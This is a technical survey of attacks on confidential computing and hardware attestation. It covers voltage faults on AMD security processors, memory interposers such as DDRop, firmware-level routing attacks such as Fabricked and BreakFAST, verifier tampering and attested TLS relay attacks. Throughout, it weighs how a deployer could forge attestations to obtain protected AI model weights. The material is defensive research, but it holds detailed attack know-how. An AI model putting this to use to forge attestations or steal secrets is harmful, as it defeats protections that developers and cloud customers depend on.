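Jacob and colleagues used a voltage fault to attack firmware TPMs, which are programs that do the work of a TPM on the processor's security core. When an AMD processor starts, permanent code in the chip loads AMD's public key from a separate memory chip on the motherboard and compares its hash with a stored value. Buhren and colleagues had already shown that a well-timed voltage drop makes this comparison accept a different key. The attacker can then sign their own firmware, and the security core will run it. Jacob and colleagues used such firmware to extract secrets unique to each processor, and derived from them the keys that protect everything the TPM stores.

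Jacob and colleagues spent about $195 on hardware, more than half of it on test probes. With practice, they could attack a new machine in two to three hours, including about half an hour of manual tuning. The machine had to restart repeatedly until a fault had the right effect. They carried out the attack on three systems with consumer Ryzen processors and decrypted a disk whose key only the TPM protected. AMD can prevent the attack only by changing the hardware or the permanent start-up code, so processors already sold will stay vulnerable. They expect that hiding the relevant wires on the motherboard would only delay an attacker.

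Servers had the same weakness. According to Shen and Qin's review of earlier work, Buhren and colleagues used the voltage attack to extract the secrets behind AMD's attestation keys on Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors. Zen 3 includes Milan, so a deployer with Milan servers could have extracted these secrets by physical attack from 2021, five years before Shen and Qin published their software-only attack.

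One step of the newer attack resembles fault injection but needs no instruments. Milan stores its root seed in fuses, tiny links that represent a 0 while intact and a 1 once burned. AMD prevented later software from reading these fuses but not from burning more of them. Software that already controls the security processor can burn one fuse, restart the server and check whether the attestation key has changed. If it has, the bit was a 0; otherwise it was already a 1. After 256 rounds the attacker knows the whole seed. By then every fuse is burned, so the processor no longer produces the key that AMD certified, but the attacker can calculate that key on any computer.

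Shen and Qin propose write-protecting the fuses or enabling an error check that AMD designed for the seed but left disabled. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an older flaw that the company had already disclosed.

### Keys from a chip's physical variations

A chip can avoid storing a key permanently by using a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives the key from the chip's own manufacturing irregularities. Many PUFs use ordinary on-chip memory, whose cells each tend to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern differs from chip to chip, and nobody can choose it in advance.

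*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 fingerprinting designs that work on existing hardware. One design runs a GPU too fast, so that its matrix multiplications contain errors, and uses the pattern of errors as a fingerprint. Fingerprints from different GPUs differed in about 56 percent of their bits, where the ideal is 50 percent. Repeated readings of the same GPU differed in about 10 percent, where the ideal is zero. A decryption key with a single wrong bit is useless, so a design this noisy needs error correction before it can produce a key.

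An attacker who opens a switched-off chip of this kind finds no stored key. But a running chip has to reconstruct the key and calculate with it, and those calculations can leak or go wrong like any others. Designs that rely on the start-up state of memory can produce the key only at boot, so the chip must then hold it somewhere until the next restart.

### What the defences cost

Constant-time code performs the same steps whatever the secret is. In the PIN example, the chip would compare all four digits before it answered. This makes the code slower, because every run takes as long as the slowest one. Roche suggests that Infineon could have replaced its divisions with modular exponentiation, which can follow a fixed sequence of steps.

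Fixed timing does not hide power use, so designers add masking. In basic masking, the chip splits each secret value into two random-looking parts and computes on them separately. Neither part alone reveals anything about the secret, so an attacker has to combine faint signals from both. Masking roughly doubles the storage and simple arithmetic, needs a constant supply of random numbers, and makes some operations much more complicated. According to *Zirah*, masking all of ML-DSA takes far more engineering work than masking its two most exposed multiplications.

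Designers are tempted to mask only part of a calculation. Caliptra, which *Mjolnir* (2026) describes as a root of trust for data-centre chips, has an accelerator for the new quantum-resistant methods. It masks one layer of a central calculation and runs the steps of the other layers in a varying order. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, found only 64 possible orders per layer, whereas a full shuffle would allow about 2²⁹⁶. They also examined masking three layers, which adds 43 percent overhead and makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Full recovery then required 20,000 on a scale that combines the number of measurements with their quality, compared with 3,000 in their main attack. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) cites a separate power-analysis result, based on measurements, against the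 accelerator's first release.

Even fully masked code can leak through the processor that runs it. *SPARC* (2026) reports such leaks in a processor that reorders instructions to save time. Its method finds them by simulation before manufacture, when designers can still change the circuit cheaply. This takes under 25 minutes for AES and about ten hours for Kyber-512, a quantum-resistant key-exchange method.

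A chip can carry detectors that react to abnormal voltage to protect against induced faults. Jacob and colleagues note that Intel has added detection circuits to its security engine. Detectors take up chip area, and one that is too sensitive would presumably reset healthy servers. A chip can also repeat an important check, or verify each signature before releasing it, but either takes extra time. An attacker can try to get past a repeated check with a second well-timed fault.

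Tying the signing key to the firmware limits what an attacker gains from a successful attack. In a scheme called DICE, the chip derives its signing key from a device secret and the measurement of the firmware, so altered firmware gets a different key even if a fault lets it start. Shen and Qin suggest a similar scheme for AMD. The drawback is that AMD could no longer issue several firmware releases under one version number, and a server with new firmware could no longer produce attestations for an older version.

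Limiting the number of signatures per key could hinder most of these attacks, because they need many measurements. But Roche succeeded about once in 40 signatures, so a limit of ten would still leave an attacker a better than one-in-five chance, and a server that attested every hour would reach that limit within half a day. The chip itself would have to enforce the limit, because the deployer can request attestations from its own servers without contacting the key service.

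### AI accelerators

One proposal for AI chips would scatter thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator. Each block would have about 40,000 transistors and would check a licence, stopping part of the chip if the licence had run out. Judging by the published experience with smart cards and payment terminals, Ansari argues that this transistor budget "appears tight" once designers add defences such as constant-time cryptography, glitch detectors and masking.

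Ansari is probably right about the individual block, but the chip as a whole seems to have room for larger blocks. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors make 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, and blocks three times as large would take 1.5 percent. The blocks may not need all the defences either, because they check licences with a public key, and that check involves no secret that a side channel could reveal. Faults are the bigger worry, because a glitch might make a block accept an invalid licence or corrupt the counter that records how much use remains. For protection against faults, Ansari prefers a single security processor in a protective enclosure, where designers can concentrate their defences.

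There is little public evidence either way for the AI chips now in use. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) pieces together how an NVIDIA GPU starts, partly from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. On boards with a separate Microchip controller, that controller acts as the root of trust and starts first, followed by three small processors inside the GPU. Much of the hand-over between them happens inside the hardware, where outsiders cannot observe it.

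No published work appears to have extracted an attestation key from the root of trust of a current NVIDIA GPU. The chips may resist such attacks, and the hundreds of watts that a large GPU draws could mask the faint signal of its security core. It is also possible that few researchers have tried, because the boards are expensive and documentation is lacking. A RAND report that Ansari quotes warns that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

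The closest public result on a GPU is *GPUBreach* (2026), which attacks the GPU's ordinary memory and did not reach the root of trust. It uses Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so intensively that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The researchers flipped bits in the tables that control memory access, which let them alter AI models, steal cryptographic keys and gain elevated privileges on the CPU. They needed no physical access, but they demonstrated the complete attack on only one GPU.

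A deployer may not need the GPU's key if it can present genuine evidence from a GPU in another machine, as in TEE.fail. Unless the verifier can tell whether the statements from the central processor and the GPU come from the same machine, the weaker of the two chips determines how hard the attack is. On public evidence, that is the central processor.

If someone breaks a GPU's root of trust in a way that firmware cannot repair, a fix will take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a security feature built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development to displace older chips in frontier AI work.

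## Making genuine hardware sign false statements

An attacker can obtain a false attestation without extracting the attestation key from the chip, by changing the data the chip reads before it signs. The resulting signature is genuine, comes from a server on the developer's approved list, and includes the verifier's nonce, but the statement it covers is false.

Genuine hardware can sign a false statement because it signs a stored measurement of the software instead of taking a new one each time. AMD's security processor computes the measurement once, when a confidential virtual machine starts. It stores the result in main memory, in an encrypted record that also shows whether the owner allows debugging. Intel's TDX firmware keeps a similar record. When the virtual machine later requests an attestation, the processor or firmware reads the record and signs its contents.

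A deployer that can change this record has two ways to get the weights. It can start a virtual machine with its own software and replace the recorded measurement with the reference value for the developer's loader, so that the key service sends the decryption key to the deployer's program. Or it can let the real loader pass the check and receive the key, then change the record to allow debugging and read the memory with debug commands.

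The GPU probably would not stop a rogue virtual machine on the deployer's own server, because the virtual machine could use one of that server's real GPUs, whose evidence would be true.

### Integrity and freshness of memory

Memory has integrity if nobody can alter a program's data without the processor detecting it. It has freshness if the processor can also tell that the data is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from reaching the page, the old line remains and still makes sense.

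A processor can detect altered data with a tag, a short value that it computes from a secret key, the address and the data. An attacker who changes the data cannot compute the new tag, but they can save old data with its old tag and later put both back, and these will still match. To detect this, the processor must keep some information about the latest version inside the chip, where the attacker cannot change it. The chip has no room to store this information separately for every block of memory, so designers use a hash tree, which condenses it into one value.

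Suppose the memory has four blocks, which contain 12, 7, 30 and 5. To keep the arithmetic small, let the hash H(a, b) of two numbers be the last two digits of 2a + 3b. The processor hashes the blocks in pairs and then hashes the two results:

H(12, 7) = 45

H(30, 5) = 75

H(45, 75) = 15

The final value, 15, is the root of the tree. The processor keeps the root on the chip and everything else in main memory. When the program changes the third block from 30 to 31, the second hash becomes 77 and the root becomes 21.

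Now an attacker puts the old 30 back, along with the old hash of 75. The next time the processor reads that block, it hashes 30 and 5 to get 75, then 45 and 75 to get 15. The chip holds 21, so the processor knows that the data is stale. The attacker cannot avoid this by restoring all the old values in main memory, because the result is still 15. (With such a simple hash they could easily find other numbers that lead to 21, but a real hash function makes that search hopeless.)

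The work grows with the size of the memory, because every write changes all the hashes between the block and the root, and each doubling of the memory adds a level. With 64-byte blocks, the tree needs 23 levels to cover SGX's old limit of 512 megabytes and 34 to cover the new one of about a terabyte. With 32-byte hashes, a simple tree like this one also takes up about half as much memory as the data it protects. Real designs reduce both the work and the storage by joining more than two values at each step and using shorter tags, but they still have to fetch and update extra data.

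*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) lists two principled defences. The first is strong cryptography, which the paper notes Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The counter tree that Intel dropped when it moved SGX to servers was of this general kind. The second is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, which makes the memory hard to reach but limits its size and flexibility.

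Server TEEs rely on access rules instead. AMD's processors keep a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every four-kilobyte page of memory. The hardware checks this table whenever a processor core or a device accesses memory, so the host cannot write to a confidential virtual machine's pages, even to restore old data. Intel marks protected memory with an extra bit per line, and an optional mode of TDX adds a cryptographic tag.

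Access rules can replace freshness only if the table is correct and nobody can reach the memory by another route. *When Memory Lies*, a talk abstract by the BadRAM researchers, similarly argues that the scalable designs need strong access control because their encryption is weaker. Researchers have since bypassed the rules by tampering with the memory hardware, and have used software to corrupt the rules themselves.

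### BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop

Every memory module carries a small chip that describes the module, including its size. In the BadRAM attack, disclosed in December 2024, the attacker changes this description to make the module appear larger than it is. The processor then uses addresses that have no memory cells of their own, and the module maps them onto cells that already have an address. The same data now has two addresses, or aliases, and the attacker uses the one that the access rules don't protect.

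De Meulemeester and Wilke broke SEV-SNP's attestation with an attack that they say costs about $10 and requires physical access to the memory module only once. They could not exploit TDX or the server version of SGX because, according to their paper *Rogue Memory*, trusted firmware on those systems checks for memory aliases at start-up.

AMD then added an alias check for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, the attestation report now shows whether the check succeeded, so a verifier can require that it did. AMD also recommends memory modules whose description nobody can overwrite. On a server without such modules, by AMD's account, an attacker with full control of the operating system may not need physical access.

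A check at start-up does not help if the memory's behaviour changes afterwards. Battering RAM, published in September 2025, uses an interposer that passes all signals through unchanged while the server starts. Later, it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls "with just a flip of a switch", according to the researchers' website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works.

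Battering RAM worked against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. Intel acknowledges that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers also confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation, and the company later took the same position on TEE.fail.

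Newer servers use DDR5, whose redesigned commands make redirecting addresses in this way impractical. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed another method in September 2026. Their interposer, DDRop, makes the memory module discard selected writes and hides the resulting error from the processor. The old value stays in memory, and the processor later reads it as if it were current. Encryption does not prevent this, because old data still decrypts correctly.

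The parts for each DDRop interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and design research. Earlier DDR5 interposers, including the one in TEE.fail, could only read memory traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full memory speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. After that one visit, an attacker who controls the host can do everything else in software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it.

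On TDX, an attacker can use the dropped writes to corrupt the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. Trusted firmware clears every new table before use. If the attacker drops those clearing writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address on the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the attack works every time.

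They used this access to overwrite the measurement of a virtual machine they had started. When that machine requested an attestation, the firmware produced a valid one containing a trusted workload's measurement. In the running example, the key service would accept this attestation and release the decryption key.

They also switched somebody else's virtual machine into debug mode. This is less precise because the processor encrypts that machine's record with a different key, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random noise. Each attempt therefore has a 50 percent chance of setting the debug bit. Once it is set, the attacker copies the memory unencrypted and restores the original record. The virtual machine keeps running, and its attestations show nothing unusual.

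TDX's optional integrity mode stops the debug attack, because its tag exposes changes made under the wrong key, but it does not stop the forged measurement. The rogue virtual machine belongs to the attacker, so the false record carries the right encryption and tag. A developer that required integrity mode would still be exposed to a deployer with a DDRop interposer. The researchers showed that DDRop can also interfere with virtual machines on AMD servers, but demonstrated forged attestations only on TDX.

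### Corrupting the routes inside AMD processors

An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which carries reads and writes between the processor cores, the memory and the attached devices. The right routes depend on the motherboard and its devices, so the motherboard's firmware (the BIOS or UEFI) sets many of them when the server boots. The hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, can change some settings later.

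On an ordinary server, it is harmless for the firmware and hypervisor to be able to reconfigure the network that carries writes to memory, because everyone who uses the machine already trusts them. SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted, but *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that they can still reconfigure this network. The security processor can do its own work correctly and still fail if its writes are misrouted on the way to memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks on this weakness in 2026.

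Fabricked interferes with start-up, when the security processor fills in the Reverse Map Table. The attacker reroutes these writes so that they never reach main memory, which leaves the real table blank. The hypervisor can then alter pages that the table should have protected. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used the attack to forge attestations and run a confidential virtual machine in debug mode, and no part of SEV-SNP detected either. They had to modify the motherboard firmware, but AMD's design does not verify that firmware, so the server started normally with SEV-SNP active.

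BreakFAST works on a running server and requires only control of the hypervisor. It is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a more privileged component to do something the attacker lacks the privilege to do. The security processor has the highest privilege on the chip, but it also carries out routine requests for the hypervisor, such as moving a page of memory. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde redirected the writes from such requests so that they changed control settings the hypervisor may not change itself. They switched off the protection that keeps attached devices out of confidential memory, then forged attestations and enabled debugging. The attacks took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and always succeeded.

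AMD (2026) rates the more serious of the two flaws behind BreakFAST at 8.5 out of 10 and warns that an attacker might be able to run their own code on the security processor. Such an attacker might also obtain the secrets behind the attestation key, as Shen and Qin did on an older generation.

Staleus exploits the processor's caches, small fast memories where cores keep recently used data before copying it to main memory. Normally the security processor receives the newest version of the data, whether it is in a cache or in main memory. Staleus changes a setting so that the security processor ignores the caches. The hypervisor can then hide recent changes from it, or overwrite its work with older data from a cache. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used this to forge the record of a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. They enabled debugging, inserted their own code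 and biased the Linux random number generator. Programs use that generator to create secret keys, so biasing it could also weaken the loader's temporary key.

In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD rates Staleus 4.0 out of 10, counts only a loss of integrity, and says that practical exploitation needs precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde, however, report a 100 percent success rate and the ability to read the virtual machine's memory. The low score seems to understate the risk for a developer that releases keys to such machines, because an attacker who can enable debugging can read those keys.

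Mior, made public in November 2026, again targets the start-up phase. In *Mior* (2026), the attacker redirects the security processor's reads as well as its writes to a device under the attacker's control. The researchers used a graphics card because they believe the security processor reads values back to check them, and the card could return the expected values. Start-up finished without errors even though part of the real table stayed uninitialised.

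According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestations described the harmless software. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on. Needing an extra device is unlikely to be an obstacle for a deployer whose servers are full of GPUs, but the deployer would still need a device it can control as fully as the attack requires.

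| Attack | What the attacker must control | Processors tested or named | AMD's firmware fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Zen 5; AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | November to December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November to December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November to December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and an attached device | One Zen 5 processor; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Security processor firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December 2026 |

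The dates are when AMD supplied, or planned to supply, the main server fixes. Customers get the platform firmware from their server's manufacturer, so it may reach them later.

### Which flaws firmware can fix

BreakFAST and Staleus require only powers that a deployer's administrators already have. Fabricked and Mior require replacing the motherboard firmware, which those administrators can usually do too. An outsider who has stolen enough administrator rights could do the same, and could attack all 1,000 servers from another country, whereas DDRop would require somebody to open each server and fit an interposer. This difference matters less for a dishonest deployer, which has physical access to its own servers and needs to succeed on only one.

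The software flaws are easier to repair. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the first fixes reached server makers on 26 November. AMD disclosed the flaw publicly in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* in April 2026, so an honest deployer that installed updates promptly could have had the fix before outsiders learned of the attack. A dishonest deployer has no reason to install it, so the developer must refuse to release keys to servers with old firmware. This requires the verifier to have a reliable way to tell which servers have the update.

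Patching a flaw quickly after it is reported does not protect against attacks made before the report. One of the processors on which Schlüter and Shinde tested Staleus went on sale in November 2022, and AMD released the fix for that generation in December 2025. If the flaw was there from the beginning, which seems likely, anyone who found it and kept it secret could have used it for about three years.

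More flaws of this kind will probably turn up. Mior is separate from Fabricked, although both leave the same table uninitialised, and it works on firmware with or without the Fabricked fix. Some of the same researchers had already corrupted that table in October 2025 with the RMPocalypse attack. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that the settings span dozens of components with subtle dependencies, and that nobody can test them exhaustively or formally verify them at scale.

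All four attacks target AMD, but this is little evidence that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel but found the analysis infeasible because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD had published documentation and source code that made the work possible. Giersfeld and colleagues' summary, *BreakFAST* (2026), leaves open whether Intel and Arm processors have similar weaknesses. Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among the more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November 2026.

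The flaws behind the attacks on memory hardware are harder to fix, though a flaw that takes physical access to exploit is not always permanent. AMD could address BadRAM with firmware because the false description is already present when the server starts, so a start-up check can find the aliases. Battering RAM and DDRop act after start-up and exploit the design of the processor's memory encryption, which does not guarantee freshness. Firmware might block a particular use of DDRop, for instance by reading back a new table to check that the clearing writes arrived, but it cannot give a terabyte of memory a hash tree at a usable speed. That would take a new processor, whose maker would have to accept the drawbacks that led Intel to drop the tree.

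An attacker who corrupts the signed record needs the vulnerable server for every forgery, whereas a stolen key works on any computer until verifiers reject it. The attacker can no longer forge attestations once a patch closes the flaw or somebody removes the interposer. The chip maker has no leaked key to revoke. For flaws like Fabricked, the developer can set a minimum firmware version to exclude servers that lack the fix. A version check does not work against DDRop, because a server with an interposer can run the latest firmware and report the same version as a server without one.

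## Tampering with the remote verifier

The attacks described so far deceive a verifier that works correctly. A deployer can also attack the verifier itself, which in the running example is part of the key service and runs in the developer's building. An attacker may alter the verifier's code so that it skips a comparison, or change the data it relies on, such as the reference values or the trusted certificates. Even if the verifier evaluates the evidence correctly, the decryption key may go to a different machine from the one that produced the evidence.

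### The checks in order

The verifier first checks the certificate chain. An attacker who adds their own key to the verifier's store of trusted root keys can issue certificates for chips that don't exist, and an ordinary computer can then pose as any number of protected servers. The effect resembles that of stealing the chip maker's root key, but it is limited to this one verifier and requires changing only one file. The developer's list of approved servers would still keep the invented chips out, unless the attacker can edit that list too.

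The verifier also has to check revocation and patch status. Intel publishes signed lists of revoked certificates and signed data on which firmware versions are up to date. The deployer cannot edit a signed list, but it can try to supply an old one. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026) describes a verifier that lets the server attach such data to its evidence, which saves a download but means the verifier must check the date. A verifier that downloads the lists itself needs a rule for failed downloads. If it continues without the list, an attacker who can block one network connection can get a revoked key or an unpatched server accepted, and the attacks that the patch stopped will work again.

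If the verifier doesn't compare nonces, or if an attacker can predict them, a deployer can reuse old attestations. This alone does not give the deployer the weights, because the key service encrypts its reply for the temporary public key in the old attestation, and the matching private key is normally lost when its virtual machine stops. But a deployer that once extracted such a private key could replay the matching attestation for as long as the verifier accepts the old image. With a working nonce check, it would have to extract a new key each time.

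The verifier compares the measurement with the reference values. An attacker who adds the hash of their own program to these values does not need to attack any hardware. They start the program in a genuine confidential virtual machine on an approved server, the chip measures it correctly, and the key service sends it the decryption key. This is probably the most attractive change for a deployer, since every signature is real and the verifier still returns correct results for all the other servers.

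Reference values can also be unreliable from the start, because the developer gets some of them from suppliers. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security company CENSUS of Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs on Google's cloud, tested how far an outsider can reproduce these values. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel enclave that signs TDX attestations from public source code and got the matching hash. It could not do the same for the TDX firmware module, because Intel offered no way to reproduce that build at the time, or for the firmware that starts the virtual machine, because Google provided no source code. A developer who uses the reference values for either piece of firmware has to trust the supplier about what code they represent.

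The policy turns these findings into a decision. It may require a minimum firmware version, forbid debug mode and admit only listed servers. If an attacker changes the policy to allow debug mode, the deployer can run the developer's real loader in that mode and read its memory. The developer may also keep several policies, such as a more lenient one for test machines, and an attacker can try to get the wrong one applied. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues warn that the verifier must not choose the policy based on reports from the code that reads the evidence, because malicious code could report anything.

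Finally, the verifier passes its result to the key service. An attacker has little to intercept if both are parts of one program, but a separate verifier has to sign the result, and whoever steals its signing key can approve any server without an attestation. A key service that doesn't check approvals properly might also accept an old one, or one issued for another server. Intel runs a service that checks attestations and returns a signed token. CENSUS advises customers to verify the token's signature and compare its contents with the attestation they submitted, because otherwise the service replaces the hardware as the root of trust. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug that illustrated this risk, and reported it to Intel.

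### Altered code and false data

An attacker may be able to alter the verifier's code without a password. The verifier reads certificates and statements from the deployer's machines, and programs that read complicated formats often have bugs. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues count 11 modules for different kinds of hardware in Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier. These modules rely on large libraries such as OpenSSL, whose certificate-reading code has had flaws that let attackers run their own code. The modules run inside the verifier with its full privileges, so a flaw in the module for one type of chip can corrupt decisions about all the others. A deployer could exploit such a flaw remotely by sending a malformed certificate.

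An attacker can add a false reference value or root certificate to the verifier's stored data without changing its code. Anyone who compares the code with the published version will find no difference, and the verifier's tests will still pass. Someone can detect the addition only by comparing the stored data with an independent copy.

The attacker's position determines which route is easier. A deployer with no contacts at the developer would look for a bug in the code that reads the deployer's evidence. An insider with permission to register new software images could add a reference value, and the change would look like any other release.

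### A correct verdict about the wrong machine

Even an untampered verifier with correct data may approve the wrong machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a verifier that reaches a confidential virtual machine only over a network cannot tell from standard attestation where the machine is, or whether someone is relaying the exchange from elsewhere. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors have studied this problem in attested TLS. TLS encrypts most web traffic, and attested TLS adds an attestation to the connection so that the client learns what software it has reached.

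In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate for its name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two designs that send an attestation instead. The client then learns which software is running but not which server it has reached, so an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. If the attacker has compromised one such server anywhere, they can read what the client sends. A cloud company would not have to interfere with the network. The blog post *Move fast, make shit* notes that the company decides where each job runs, so it can send a chosen customer to the compromised machine. In the running example, the list of approved servers rules out diversion to outside machines, but the deployer could still direct every request to an approved server that it has compromised.

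In a relay attack, the evidence comes from a healthy machine, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to prevent this by including values from the connection in the signed evidence. Four used a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate nonce for the attestation, the server's temporary public key, or a value computed from the client's opening message. The other three used combinations. None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The tests used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network, so the result applies to the designs and not just to careless implementations.

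A relay attack is simplest when the evidence contains only a nonce. The attacker receives the client's nonce, forwards it to a genuine server, and passes the signed reply back. If the evidence contains the server's temporary public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. With that key they can complete the client's connection themselves, and the genuine evidence will still match the key used in the connection.

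A link to the secret that protects this connection is missing. In TLS, each side picks a secret number, sends the other a number computed from it, and arrives at a shared secret. In a small version of the calculation, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number and sends the remainder after division by 23. The client picks 6 and sends 8. The attacker picks 15 and sends 19. The client raises 19 to the power of 6, the attacker raises 8 to the power of 15, and both get a remainder of 2. The attacker also opens a connection to the genuine server, which picks 4 and sends 4, and the shared secret on that connection is 3.

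If the genuine server's evidence included a hash of its shared secret, that would be the hash of 3. The client expects the hash of 2, so it would reject the evidence. The attacker could pass the client's and the server's numbers through unchanged, so that both computed the same secret, but the attacker would not know that secret and could not read the traffic.

Evidence sent during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection, cannot be tied to the key that protects the later data, because that key depends on almost the whole handshake, including the message that carries the evidence. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, conclude that such evidence can at best be tied to the handshake's temporary keys. They favour attestation after the handshake, when both sides can derive a value from the finished connection and the server can include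 it in what it signs. The client must not send anything sensitive until attestation succeeds.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that attests that the server's one-time number for the connection came from inside the protected machine. The system holds back outgoing traffic until the check is complete. Existing applications and certificates do not have to change.

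*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* had already warned in 2018 of relay attacks in which a compromised machine presents another machine's properties as its own. Yet Sardar himself still recommended attestation during the handshake in an earlier conference abstract, as a way to combine high security with low delay.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the replies

The relay flaw received a CVE number in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel servers. The attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key, for instance through physical access or a side channel. No patch existed at the time of publication, and the suggested precautions, such as current firmware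 and stricter policies, only reduce the risk.

Weak random numbers could also let an attacker guess the temporary key instead of extracting it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues mention a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

They list several other affected systems: Contrast from Edgeless Systems, a project adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's AI system, which SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies as Private Processing for WhatsApp. NCC Group (2025) had spent 115 person-days reviewing Meta's system in the first half of 2025, with attested TLS in scope, so expert review does not seem to be enough to rule out such flaws.

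Several developers changed their approach. The consortium's project archived its code in July 2026, and a related internet standard proposal was withdrawn a day later. Privasys, another supplier, moved to attestation after the handshake in September. Edgeless Systems published security advisories, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable that month. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, a technical reply from Cocos AI, acknowledge that the findings cover their product.

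Van Lare (2026) replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in one way of tying attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the researchers' remedy supports him on this point. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security correctly commented that users of confidential computing still depend on other services, such as identity and key management, but this doesn't bear directly on relay.

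Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for hardware attacks such as BadRAM and Fabricked, and infer that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because TEE.fail allows complete forgery but has no score, as physical attacks are out of scope. The relay attack on Cocos AI also starts with a stolen key, which an attacker might well get through one of those hardware attacks.

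In the running example, the consequences of a relay attack depend on how the key service sends the decryption key. If an attested TLS connection is the key's only protection, a successful relay delivers the key to the deployer. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the service also encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key in the attestation, so a relay without the matching private key cannot decrypt it. A deployer that can read the virtual machine's secrets from memory would defeat that design, and probably attestation after the handshake as well.

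Sakurai proposes to counter both diversion and relay with proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. This again does not help a developer that suspects the deployer.

### Evidence from the processor and the GPU

The central processor and the GPU sign separate attestations, which may come from different computers. Chuang and colleagues exploited this in TEE.fail to attack applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX virtual machines. They forged the processor's attestation with the stolen Intel key and passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

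*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that the GPUs do not tie their attestation reports to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can therefore borrow a valid report from another GPU. Sending the same nonce to the processor and the GPU does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward the nonce to a GPU in another building. Two valid signatures would show that a protected processor and a protected GPU both signed recently, but the developer needs to know that the processor will send the weights to that GPU.

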